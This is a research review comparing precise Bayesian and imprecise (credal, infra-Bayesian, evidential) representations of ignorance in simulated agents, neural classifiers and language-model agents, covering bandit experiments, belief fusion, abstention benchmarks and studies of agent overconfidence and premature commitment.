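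However, an agent that always follows the same member of its set of priors acts exactly like a precise agent with that prior. If that prior assigns zero probability to the coin being swapped, the agent will be slow to notice a swap. If it is certain that disobedience brings ruin, the agent will never disobey. To learn better than the precise agent, the agent must sometimes switch to another prior when the evidence counts against its current one, and it needs a rule for switching that doesn't make it abandon its experiments halfway.

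## Simulated agents with explicit beliefs

A maximin agent may refuse free evidence, and a precise agent may never test a groundless fear. Simulations can measure how often each happens and how much it harms the agent, which arguments about single cases can't do. The most useful simulations for judging the critics' claim change how an agent represents its ignorance while keeping its evidence and exploration the same, but few simulations do this.

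### The trap bandit

In May 2026, researchers presented what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learner. They tested it on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called "arms", and has to learn their rewards. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is also either safe or risky. In a risky world, the arm that gives rewards more often is a trap that occasionally makes the agent lose 1,000.

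All the agents had the same prior over which arm pays more. The Bayesian agents also had a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probabilities to "safe" and "risky" and judged each arm by the worse of the two. It chose greedily, taking whichever arm looked best at the moment. Some of the Bayesian agents did the same, and the others used Thompson sampling, which acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from the agent's beliefs.

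| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior on risk | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.045 | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 0.045 | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.645 | 624.0 | 960.0 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 0.080 | 38.4 | 115.2 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 580.8 | 950.4 |
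| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 7.6 |

When nearly all worlds were risky, the Bayesian agents whose prior gave risk a very low probability did very badly, and Thompson sampling barely helped them. The greedy Bayesian with the right prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about a hundred times the greedy Bayesian's.

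### How much fear is enough

The table contains no prior between 1 and 99 per cent, and the result depends heavily on that gap. We need the trap's odds to find the prior at which a Bayesian would change its behaviour, and we can infer those odds from the regrets.

In a safe world, the wrong arm yields 0.4 less per pull than the right one. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret levelled off at 40, so a run must last 100 rounds. In a risky world, regret levelled off at 960, or 9.6 per pull. Apart from catastrophes, the trap yields 0.4 more than the other arm, so catastrophes must reduce the reward by an average of 10 per pull. That is a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000. At that rate, an agent that kept pulling the trap until its first catastrophe would have one within 100 pulls in 63 per cent of runs, close to the 64.5 per cent observed for the two agents with the bad prior.

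If a greedy Bayesian assigns risk a probability α, it expects 0.7 − 10α from the better-paying arm and 0.3 from the other. It avoids the better-paying arm once α exceeds 4 per cent. The threshold is the same while the agent is unsure which arm is which, because its uncertainty shrinks the difference between the arms' expected values without changing its sign.

A Bayesian that began at 10 or 50 per cent would have avoided the trap about as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. Even one that began at 5 per cent could pull the trap about 23 times without harm before its credence that the trap was dangerous dropped below the threshold. The researchers call the 1 per cent prior severely misspecified, but the problem was realizable, so in the terms used here only the prior was bad. Its odds were wrong by a factor of nearly 10,000, which is too large to count as the small fault that fragile learning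 requires.

A Bayesian with a higher prior on risk would avoid the arm, as the infra-Bayesian agent does, and would lose about 40 in a safe world because it would never learn that the arm is harmless. The Bayesian with the 1 per cent prior loses almost nothing in a safe world but about 609 on average in a risky one. The two policies do equally well on average when roughly 6 per cent of worlds are risky. The experiment used 1 and 99 per cent, one on each side of that point, and each kind of agent won once.

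A designer who has no idea how many worlds are risky can still give the agent a single distribution. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies agents that face the worst-case prior, the one under which the best policy's expected regret is highest. In its simulated bandits, that prior generally treats all the arms alike, which makes them as hard to tell apart as possible. By the same reasoning, the worst-case prior on risk in the trap bandit is about 6 per cent, where the agent has the least basis for choosing between boldness and caution. An agent with a slightly higher prior would never lose much more than 40 on average. A designer can therefore guard against the worst case without using a credal set. But the designer would have chosen this prior for its effects, whether or not anyone believed it, and critics of precise probability could fairly call that a partial concession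 to their view.

### Odds that may change at any time

In another of the infra-Bayesian experiments, an unknown mechanism sets new odds for each arm in every round. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes the second arm, which guarantees it an average reward of at least 0.4. It is designed not to learn from past rewards because, however often the first arm has given rewards, the mechanism could lower that arm's odds as soon as the agent switches to it.

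The researchers compared this agent with classical agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of the permitted payoffs. An agent certain that the arms pay 0.7 and 0.4 takes the first arm. If they actually pay 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 a round relative to the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent can lose at most 0.3 a round. The researchers acknowledge that a uniform prior would also favour the second arm, which it expects to pay 0.6 against 0.5 for the first. The comparison therefore establishes only the undisputed point that some priors are bad.

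If the odds are in fact fixed, the infra-Bayesian agent loses reward by not learning. Suppose the odds are 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second. A Bayesian that started with uniform priors and assumed fixed odds would find that the second arm yields about 0.4, try the first arm, and stay there. The infra-Bayesian agent would stay with the second arm and lose an average of 0.3 per round. Against a real opponent, however, the Bayesian's willingness to switch would be a weakness.

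Two smaller tests checked the program itself. In the first, the infra-Bayesian agent was given a single distribution instead of a set, and it made the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian. The differences elsewhere therefore come from the unweighted set and the worst-case rule. The second test was Newcomb's problem, in which one box always holds $1 and a predictor puts $10 in another only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. The agent took only the predictor's box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55 per cent, which is the best policy. But it knew the whole set-up in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

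### An agent that never starts

*The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) makes the opposite complaint, that imprecise agents are the ones that stop learning. The essay responds to the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni, who argues that people understand the long-run effects of their actions too poorly to compare those actions by how much total good they do. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the essay and its code. The person who posted it chose the line of argument from several that the model proposed, read the text and the code, and reproduced the results.

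In the main simulation, an agent chooses 500 times among ten projects and a safe option worth 0. The projects' true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each attempt at a project returns its value plus noise with a standard deviation of 2. One agent is precise, has the correct prior and uses Thompson sampling. Two imprecise agents share a credal set of priors whose means run from −1.5 to 1.5. One of them picks at random among the options that maximality permits. The other takes the safe option unless some project has a positive expected value under every prior in the set.

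Over 300 runs, the precise agent earned about 661 on average and the free-picking imprecise agent about 670, a difference well within the noise. Someone who knew the best project from the start would have earned about 770. The imprecise agent that preferred the safe option earned nothing, because it never tried a project. Its initial interval for every project included 0, and without trying a project it could not narrow the interval.

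The two imprecise agents had identical beliefs and updated them identically, so the whole difference between 670 and 0 comes from their choice rules. A greedy precise agent whose prior mean for every project is −1.5 would also never try anything. The safe-option agent behaves exactly like that agent because it always uses its most pessimistic prior.

The free-picking agent succeeds because every prior in its credal set has the same variance, a quarter of the noise variance, and so counts as only four imaginary observations. After n attempts at a project, the agent's interval for the project's value is 12/(4 + n) wide, which is 3 at the start and 0.5 after 20 attempts. The same kind of limit on imaginary data lets Walley's model learn from a bag of marbles. If the set included priors that counted as arbitrarily many imaginary observations, the agent would pick at random for all 500 rounds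 and earn about 0. The simulation shows that moderate imprecision can reduce earnings only slightly, but it provides no evidence in favour of vacuous beliefs.

The essay's second model removes feedback. An agent with no evidence about two opposite actions makes a best guess and does no better than a coin toss, as one would expect. Its third model is more ambitious and tries to represent unawareness. A familiar domain pays 1 a round. An unfamiliar one pays 2 a round with probability p, and otherwise does a single harm of 50. One visit reveals which, after which the agent can stay or go home. Over T rounds, visiting is better if

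p > 51/(T + 51)

The threshold is 0.84 for 10 rounds and 0.09 for 500. An imprecise agent whose values of p run from 0.15 to 0.9 will visit if it has 500 rounds left, because p is above 0.09 in every member of its credal set.

DiGiovanni's reply makes three objections. First, he never recommended inaction. He claims that impartial concern for others gives no reason to favour any option, including inaction, and that other kinds of reason may then decide. Second, becoming aware of some new considerations is much easier than becoming aware of all those that determine whether an action does more good than harm, and the model requires the latter. Third, nobody knows T. The model supports this last objection. With p as low as 0.15, visiting is better only if more than 289 rounds remain, so an agent whose range for T runs from 100 to 500 again has no determinate answer.

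dan.pandori accepted that DiGiovanni does not favour inaction, and answered that the remaining disagreement is empirical: how little people know about long-run effects, and how hard it is to learn more. That seems right, and the simulation can't settle it. The third model assumes that one visit reveals everything and that the harm happens once and has a known size. It also has the agent give a range of probabilities to the unfamiliar domain being good, so the agent isn't unaware of that possibility.

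### Agents that see the same evidence

In a coin-betting game, a player sees how each coin lands whether or not it bets, so the effects of its beliefs can be separated from those of exploration. *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, 2024) found that imprecise agents did worse than a standard Bayesian in short simulated runs. *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of game in detail. There are 1,000 games, each with five tosses of a coin of unknown bias. On every fifth toss, players may bet on heads, bet on tails or abstain. A bet on heads costs a randomly chosen price δ, a bet on tails costs 1 − δ, and a winning bet returns 1. The benchmark is a Bayesian with a uniform prior.

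The wider an agent's credal set, the more slowly its beliefs approached the observed frequency and the worse it did. Walley's model illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a maximin agent has seen equal numbers of heads and tails from a fair coin, and abstains whenever the price falls inside its interval. If its priors count as two imaginary tosses, it gives up 11 per cent of the available profit after four real tosses and almost none after a hundred. If they count as a hundred imaginary tosses, it still gives up a quarter of the profit after a hundred real ones.

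Radzvilas and colleagues report that no decision rule has yet removed the problem and that some make it worse. They then gave Dempster–Shafer agents the same initial beliefs and decision rules. After the same evidence, these agents' intervals are never wider than the imprecise Bayesian's and are sometimes narrower, but this didn't solve the problem. In *ambiguity coherence and performance*, Peden reaches a similar conclusion about Alpha Cut, a rule that discards members of the set that predicted the evidence too poorly. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, a short account for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, emphasises that these results go beyond belief inertia. The agents do learn, but they take longer to act on what they have learned.

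This is the cleanest evidence against the critics, because every agent gets the same data. But the benchmark agent has a good prior. If coins of every bias are equally common, its uniform prior exactly describes how the coins are chosen, and no other rule can beat it on average. A precise agent that began with Beta(500,500) would do badly with a strongly biased coin, and many imprecise agents would beat it. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from the choice of prior, which was awful for the losing Bayesian in the trap bandit and excellent for the winning one in the coin game.

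Morenville and Piette (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty*, compared two kinds of agent in games with hidden pieces. Some had only a list of the arrangements still possible, and others had estimated probabilities for each hidden piece. Both agents in each pair used the same planning method. The probabilities gave no clear advantage. Over 1,000 matches, agents with them won 50.2 or 50.9 per cent of the time in a small version of Stratego and 50.1 or 50.9 per cent in the bidding game Goofspiel. Better planning had a much larger effect, with the better planners winning about 80 per cent of Goofspiel matches. However, the agents without probabilities planned by filling in the hidden pieces at random, giving each value still allowed an equal chance. In effect they applied the principle of indifference, so the experiment compares a crude distribution with a refined one. It does not test an agent that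 keeps the possibilities unweighted.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) uses a credal set to make decisions. The agent keeps every distribution that explains the nearby data almost as well as the best-fitting one, so the set is wide where data are scarce. It then prepares for the worst distribution in the set. Löhr and colleagues report that the agent reliably avoids catastrophic decisions in classification, under shifts in the data and in reinforcement learning, and gives up little average performance. They warn that risk-averse methods that rely on a single estimate may fail where the agent knows least.

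If ten earlier visits to a place were all harmless, the best-fitting estimate of the danger is 0. A credal agent that keeps every estimate at least a tenth as likely as the best allows for a danger of up to 21 per cent. A Bayesian with a uniform prior puts the danger at 1 in 12, which is enough to make it avoid anything disastrous. The warning therefore applies to agents that trust the best-fitting estimate, but not to a Bayesian with a reasonable prior.

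### Groups and markets

The simulation closest to the critics' picture of recovery from error models a population of agents. In *Imprecise Belief Fusion Improves Multi-agent Social Learning*, Liu, Lawry and Crosscombe (2026) represent each agent's belief as a set of possible worlds, out of four, with no probabilities. Agents receive noisy evidence and meet in pairs to merge their beliefs. If their two sets are similar enough, as determined by a threshold γ, both agents keep only the worlds the sets share. Otherwise, both adopt every world in either set.

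Suppose one agent allows worlds A and B and the other allows B and C, so their sets share one world out of three. With γ = 0, which Liu and colleagues call precise fusion, both agents become certain of B. With γ = 1/3, both then allow A, B and C.

Liu and colleagues started 97 per cent of a very large population certain of the wrong world. The evidence was wrong about each fact 40 per cent of the time. In each round an agent had a 50 per cent chance of merging its beliefs and, if it was still unsure, a 50 per cent chance of receiving evidence. With precise fusion, all the agents soon agreed on the wrong world. With γ = 1/3 they first became less certain and then agreed on the truth. With γ = 3/4 they never agreed on anything, even when 97 per cent of them had started out right. Moderate imprecision also helped in simulated populations of 100 to 400, and it helped more in the larger ones.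 When agents received plenty of evidence relative to how often they met, both methods worked, so imprecision gave no advantage.

Imprecision does cure premature commitment here, but this depends on a rule of the simulation. An agent stops collecting evidence once it is certain, and contrary evidence could not change its belief even if it continued. Imprecise fusion makes agents unsure, so they go back to collecting evidence. A Bayesian that gave the wrong world 97 per cent and each of the others 1 per cent would never be certain. If it kept collecting this evidence, it would return to even odds between the wrong world and the right one after about 28 pieces on average. The experiment is a good argument against certainty and against letting certainty end inquiry, but it doesn't compare imprecise agents with precise ones that keep some doubt.

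A precise agent suffers more lasting damage if its hypotheses exclude the truth. In simulated markets, *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) finds that a Bayesian trader with a finite set of wrong models may do well at first but eventually loses its whole share of the wealth. If one of its models is correct, it survives whatever its prior, though a poor prior leaves it with a smaller share. The outcomes differ because losses from wrong models compound. If traders stake their wealth in proportion to their probabilities, an extra log loss of 0.02 a round shrinks a trader's relative wealth by a factor of nearly 500 million over a thousand rounds, whereas the loss from a poor prior stops growing. The trader's rivals are no-regret learners, which adjust their strategy based on past results and need no model of the market. Their success supports the critics' worry about missing hypotheses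 more than it supports credal sets.

### A danger on the wrong arm

In all of these environments, the designer decides which worlds exist, how common they are and which of them the agent can describe. The choice of worlds and their frequencies can determine which agent does best, as the trap bandit's reversal between 99 and 1 per cent shows. The choice of which worlds the agent can describe limits what any of the results imply about unawareness. The problems are also tiny. The infra-Bayesian program handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no lasting states, so it can't yet handle environments in which one action changes what the next can achieve.

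Moving the trap in the trap bandit illustrates the limit. Both kinds of agent assume that a trap, if there is one, is under the better-paying arm. If it is under the worse-paying arm instead, the infra-Bayesian agent settles on that arm to guard against a trap under the other, and loses an average of 10.4 a pull. The Bayesian agent that gave risk a 1 per cent chance takes the better-paying arm and avoids the trap. The infra-Bayesian agent has only one hypothesis that allows a catastrophe on the worse-paying arm, which is that this arm is the better-paying one in a risky world. When a catastrophe happens, the agent therefore wrongly concludes that this arm pays more, because its hypotheses never included the true explanation.

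## Experiments with trained neural networks

The simulated agents had priors and hypotheses that a researcher could write down. A neural network has neither in explicit form. It consists of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs fit the training data. Researchers have compared networks that output a measure of ignorance along with their predictions with networks that use ordinary probabilities. Most of these comparisons use image classifiers that have already finished learning. Studies of language-model agents address premature commitment and recovery from error more directly, but most only observe how existing agents behave, and none varies how the agents represent what they don't know.

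### One photograph, three measures of ignorance

Suppose engineers train five networks to tell cats, dogs and foxes apart, using the same photographs but different random starting weights. For a new photograph, four of the networks give cat a probability of 0.8 and dog and fox 0.1 each. The fifth gives dog 0.8 and cat and fox 0.1 each.

A Bayesian ensemble treats the five networks as a sample from a single distribution over hypotheses. It averages their predictions, which gives cat 0.66, dog 0.24 and fox 0.10. The entropy of this average is 1.22 bits, compared with 0.92 bits for each network's prediction. The difference, 0.30 bits, is the ensemble's ignorance under the measure used for the two coins.

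A credal ensemble keeps every mixture of the five predictions and gives the mixtures no weights. The probabilities of cat and dog each range from 0.1 to 0.8, while fox stays at 0.1. Every member of the set gives each class at least 0.1, and the remaining 0.7 is split between cat and dog in an unknown proportion. The generalised Hartley measure multiplies each amount whose split is unknown by the logarithm of the number of classes that share it, so the ignorance here is 0.7 × log₂ 2 = 0.7 bits. Another measure subtracts the lowest entropy in the set from the highest, which gives 0.45 bits.

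If only one of a hundred networks favoured dog, the Bayesian measure would fall to 0.02 bits, but both credal measures would stay the same. One badly trained network can therefore make a credal ensemble's measured ignorance very high.

Murat Sensoy and colleagues introduced the evidential network in 2018. It uses one network instead of an ensemble. For each photograph, it outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution and its counts to more than two classes. Counts of 6.6, 2.4 and 1.0 give the same prediction as the Bayesian ensemble above. The usual measure of ignorance is the number of classes divided by the total count, here 3/10. Counts of 66, 24 and 10 would give the same prediction with an ignorance of 3/100.

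Evidential networks output a Dirichlet distribution, which is an ordinary second-order distribution, so a precise agent could hold the same beliefs. Researchers often describe these beliefs in Dempster-Shafer terms, with, for example, 0.56 of the belief on cat, 0.14 on dog and 0.30 on the undivided set of all three classes.

### The same ensemble with and without weights

Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, came close to isolating the effect of representation, though they used random forests of ten decision trees each rather than neural networks. The Bayesian version gave the trees equal prior weights and updated those weights on the training data. The credal version allowed every set of prior weights in which each tree had between half and twice an equal share.

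If the five networks above all fit the training data equally well, this rule would allow the dissenting network's weight to range from 0.1 to 0.4, and the Hartley measure would be 0.21 bits instead of 0.7. The result therefore depends heavily on the permitted factor, for which Shaker and Hüllermeier say they used a default value.

The test let each classifier abstain on the cases where it was most uncertain, which should raise accuracy if its uncertainty estimates are good. On a range of standard datasets, with 100 random splits of each, the two versions were nearly indistinguishable when they abstained according to total uncertainty. When they abstained according to ignorance alone, the credal version with the Hartley measure seemed to do somewhat better, while the credal version that subtracted the lowest entropy from the highest did poorly. The formula for measuring ignorance therefore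 mattered at least as much as the choice between weights and no weights.

In *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023) train a Bayesian neural network for each combination of several priors and several assumptions about how the data arise, so two of each would require four networks. They keep all mixtures of the results and measure ignorance as the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among them. They report that this method separates ignorance from randomness better than a single Bayesian network or an ordinary ensemble, and that it improves motion prediction for self-driving cars and a model of blood glucose for an artificial pancreas. These results don't contradict the earlier one, since a formula that worked badly for small forests may work well for these networks.

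Caprio and colleagues argue that choosing a single prior assumes perfect knowledge of the right one. One possible reply is that a precise agent can average several priors. Their method also takes more computation, which they consider justified in safety-critical systems.

### Abstaining on difficult images

The most recent comparison, *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, September 2026), starts from disagreement among the people who label images. If 35 of 50 people call an animal a cat, 10 a dog and 5 a fox, engineers would normally train a network on the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Wang and Chau keep only the claim that cat has a probability of at least 0.7, and leave the other 0.3 unassigned.

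Their network has two output layers. The pessimistic layer trains against the least favourable distribution consistent with the label, which puts the 0.3 of probability that the label leaves unassigned on the class to which that layer assigns the lowest probability. The optimistic layer trains against the most favourable distribution. The prediction is the average of the two outputs, and the distance between them measures ignorance. If one layer outputs 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 and the other outputs 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the distance is 0.3.

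Wang and Chau compared this network with six alternatives, which they trained on ordinary probabilities from the same annotations. The deep ensemble had five networks. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble by running one network five times with random parts switched off, and the Laplace bridge is another approximation to a Bayesian network. Decalibration produces a credal set from an ordinary classifier, and DAPPr approximates a set of graded possibilities by a Dirichlet distribution.

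The first figure in each cell of the table is the accuracy on all images, in per cent. The second is the average accuracy over all rates of abstention, when the network abstains on the images with the highest measured ignorance. The labels came from about 50 people per image, from a teacher network, or from single labels that Wang and Chau softened by 5 per cent.

| Method | Representation | People's labels, 10 classes | Teacher's labels, 100 classes | Softened labels, 100 classes |
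|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Chau's network | Credal | 87.0 / 97.1 | 77.2 / 90.6 | 79.3 / 93.4 |
| Decalibration | Credal | 84.3 / 94.9 | 71.0 / 73.3 | 76.2 / 90.7 |
| Deep ensemble | Ensemble | 87.0 / 96.9 | 72.7 / 86.5 | 80.3 / 93.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Approximately Bayesian | 85.6 / 96.6 | 71.1 / 83.2 | 76.1 / 91.8 |
| Laplace bridge | Approximately Bayesian | 87.0 / 95.9 | 73.1 / 63.4 | 79.3 / 74.5 |
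| Evidential | Dirichlet | 85.0 / 96.7 | 33.1 / 65.8 | 26.3 / 58.5 |
| DAPPr | Possibilistic | 86.6 / 97.2 | 72.5 / 78.3 | 75.1 / 91.9 |

The second figure rises with general accuracy as well as self-knowledge. A classifier with accuracy a that abstained at random would average a, and one that always declined its own mistakes first would average a × (1 − ln a). To separate self-knowledge from accuracy, we can calculate how much of this possible gain each method achieved. With people's labels, Wang and Chau's network achieved about 83 per cent of it, the deep ensemble 82, and the evidential network and DAPPr about 85 each. With the teacher's labels, Wang and Chau's network achieved 67 per cent and the deep ensemble 60. With softened labels, both achieved 77.

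Using a credal or Bayesian method did not by itself guarantee good performance. Decalibration, a credal method, achieved only about a tenth of the possible gain with the teacher's labels. The Laplace bridge, a Bayesian method, did worse than random abstention in both 100-class tests.

Wang and Chau prefer a combined score that also counts calibration, meaning how closely a network's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Their network had the best average score in every setting they report except one with softened labels. The score rescales each quantity between the worst and best methods in the comparison, so it depends on which methods are included. With people's labels, their network scores 86.0 and the deep ensemble 77.6. Most of that gap comes from their network's better calibration, since the two are equally accurate and nearly equal at abstaining. Their method also takes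 less computation than the ensemble because it uses one network instead of five.

Wang and Chau prove a bound on the prediction error, with a penalty that grows with the average width of the credal labels. The bound assumes that each label contains the true distribution, but they acknowledge that labels from a limited number of people may not contain it. Credal labels can therefore be misspecified in the same way as a precise agent's hypotheses. For example, if 70 per cent of all people would call an image a cat, more than 70 per cent of a sample of 50 will do so about 45 per cent of the time, and the label will then exclude the true distribution.

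### Images of an unfamiliar kind

It is easier for a network to decline to classify a blurred picture of a cat than to recognize that a picture shows nothing it has learned about. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) tests a network that assigns belief to sets of classes, as Dempster and Shafer's theory allows. Ten classes form 1,013 sets of two or more, so the network keeps only a small selection, such as 20.

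Manchingal trained the new network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on images of house numbers and landscapes. In other tests, Manchingal trained it on handwritten digits and tested it on images of clothing or Japanese characters. The networks used for comparison included a Bayesian network and a standard one. Manchingal reports that the new network detected unfamiliar images better than traditional approaches did. In one test on a handwritten 3, its uncertainty stayed low while the digit was within 30 degrees of upright and rose when the digit was rotated further.

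The width of the network's credal set also gave information that its confidence did not. On familiar images, confidence was mostly high and the sets were narrow, but on unfamiliar images the width varied and depended less on confidence. This supports the critics' point that a single probability can leave out useful information.

Even the network's widest credal set covers only the ten classes it learned, so the result doesn't show that the network represents unawareness. Given a picture of a house number, the network can represent complete ignorance about which animal or vehicle the picture shows, but not the possibility that it shows neither. Engineers have to treat high ignorance as a warning of something new, even though an ordinary photograph of a cat can also produce it if the photograph is hard to classify. Wang and Chau left out tests on unfamiliar images partly because their measure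 reflects doubt about labels, whereas such tests concern a change in the inputs. They also cite recent criticism of using these tests to judge measures of ignorance.

Networks that output sets are also hard to score, because a vacuous prediction always contains the truth. Manchingal proposes a score that adds the distance between the truth and the set to a penalty for the set's width. The user chooses the size of the penalty, which determines how much caution is worth, much as a decision rule does for an imprecise agent.

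### Counts that do not count the data

An evidential network's counts look like amounts of evidence, but training need not make them so. Consider one common way to train such a network. For a given kind of photograph, let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the true shares of the three classes. The network chooses a Dirichlet distribution D to minimise

average under D of [−Σ qₖ × ln pₖ] + λ × KL(D ‖ uniform)

where pₖ is the probability of class k, and the second term penalises distance from a uniform distribution. The solution has the counts

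1 + q₁/λ, 1 + q₂/λ, 1 + q₃/λ

The number of photographs doesn't appear in this solution. If the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and λ is 0.1, the counts are 8, 3 and 2, and the ignorance is 3/13. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would hold this distribution after ten typical photographs, but the evidential network still has it after ten million. If the designer sets λ to 0.01, the ignorance falls to 0.03 without any new data. With no penalty, the best solution has infinite counts, so the network's ignorance should be zero from the start.

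Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman argued in 2022 that losses of this kind don't reward a network for reporting its ignorance faithfully. In 2024, Maohao Shen and colleagues showed that several evidential methods still report ignorance even with unlimited data.

The measure can still be useful for deciding when a network should abstain, because only the order matters there, and the network just has to give higher ignorance to the images it will get wrong. The evidential network did this as well as any major rival on the images that people had labelled. Ranking is not enough for an agent that must decide whether more data would help, because the agent needs to know how much it has already learned.

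A more thorough reply is to change the method. Bertrand Charpentier and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a network should estimate how dense the training data are near each input and use that estimate to set its counts. Shen and colleagues suggested training an evidential network to match an ensemble of networks, each trained on a different resample of the data. Its ignorance estimate then reflects how much the data leave uncertain, but the designer has to train the ensemble first, which evidential networks were supposed to make unnecessary. Both methods keep an ordinary second-order distribution, so the fault lies in the training rather than in the use of probability.

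### Agents that settle early

Unlike an image classifier, a language-model agent chooses what to look at next. At each step, it writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a search engine, and reads the result. An early misreading of the task can affect every later search.

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (June 2026), Mehta and Datta tried to detect settling inside the model. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions need facts from several documents. At every step they recorded the model's hidden state, a list of 8,192 internal values at a chosen layer, and measured how similar these lists were across the ten runs. High similarity at step 4 would suggest that the runs had already converged.

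Questions with more similar hidden states at step 4 showed less variation in the number of steps the agent took. The correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12 per cent of the differences between questions. The strongest correlations at the same step were −0.65 for Qwen-2.5-72B and −0.36 for Phi-3-Medium, a smaller model. For Llama, the correlation reached −0.83 at step 3 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. All three models date from 2024.

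Similarity in the retrieved documents explained most of the effect on HotpotQA, since runs that read similar documents had similar hidden states and behaved similarly. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63, and controlling for it removed the association with hidden states. That association was also confined to easy questions, with a correlation of −0.02 on hard ones.

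The measure didn't separate right answers from wrong ones either. Average similarity was 0.90 for 62 questions that the agent usually got right, and 0.93 for 21 that it usually got wrong while repeating the same answer. The second group may include correct answers that a strict check rejected. When Mehta and Datta later used a more lenient check on 100 HotpotQA questions, the ordinary agent was right 92 per cent of the time.

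They also told the agent, at step 3, to commit to a reasoning strategy. This reduced the variation in its number of steps by 28 per cent compared with irrelevant text of the same length, but accuracy hardly changed, at 91 per cent against 90. If the agent had often been about to correct itself, the instruction should have hurt accuracy more. But this is weak evidence against premature commitment, because the agent could answer most of the questions.

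Mehta and Datta call settling "premature" only when it prevents a useful revision, and they say they never directly observed such a case. Their study measures commitment but doesn't vary how the agent represents its ignorance. Its practical warning is that ten runs may agree and all be wrong.

### Confidence about unfinished and finished work

Overconfidence can make an agent stop checking. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues studied overconfidence in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which ask for changes to real software. Each of three models attempted the tasks. A separate copy of the same model then estimated the probability of success, either from the task alone or after reading the proposed change. In a last condition, the copy had to look for bugs first.

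| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the attempt | Estimate after reading the change | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The estimates were also only weakly related to which attempts succeeded. When one success and one failure were picked at random, GPT-5.2-Codex had given the success the higher estimate 62 per cent of the time before the attempt and 58 per cent after reading the change. The other two models also did slightly worse after reading the change. The differences are too small to be statistically reliable on 100 tasks, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution anchors the reviewer. In one case, a model estimated a 45 per cent chance of success on a browser feature because it might not know the exact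 setting required. It raised the estimate to 82 per cent after reading a tidy implementation that turned out to fail.

When Claude Opus 4.5 judged attempts in progress, its average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at the three-quarter mark, which was below its true success rate. The estimate fell slightly more on attempts that later succeeded than on those that failed, so the drop in confidence did not help identify the attempts that would fail.

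Looking for bugs lowered the estimates of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 more on failures than on successes, though the difference wasn't statistically reliable. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates equally on both. A standard statistical correction to GPT-5.2-Codex's original estimates improved calibration far more, cutting the average error from 0.42 to 0.01.

This gives some support to defenders of precise probabilities, because rescaling the numbers corrected the overconfidence without any separate representation of ignorance. But rescaling didn't make the model better at telling good work from bad, and after the correction most of its estimates would have to be fairly close to 35 per cent. Kaddour and colleagues observed overconfidence, but they did not compare agents that stated a single probability with agents that stated a range, or test whether overconfidence made an agent stop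 too soon.

### Wrong turns in conversation

In May 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues published the most direct evidence about recovery. They took tasks that a user could state in one message and split each into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. They tested 15 language models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on six kinds of task in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

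Laban and colleagues found that models performed 39 per cent worse on average when the instructions arrived in pieces over several messages. The models did nearly as well as usual when they received all the pieces in a single message, so the rewording didn't cause the drop. Their best attempts were only a little worse when the instructions were spread out, but the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled. The models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it even after later messages had shown it to be wrong.

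This result fits the definition of premature commitment better than the hidden-state study does, because the models received the correcting information and failed to use it properly. It also resembles Kaur and colleagues' complaint that an assistant may be confident because its description of the task is poor. But the models may simply be bad at combining instructions spread over a long conversation, including their own mistaken answers. The experiment didn't include a model that kept several readings of the task open, so it doesn't show whether doing so would help. The models are also more than a year old.

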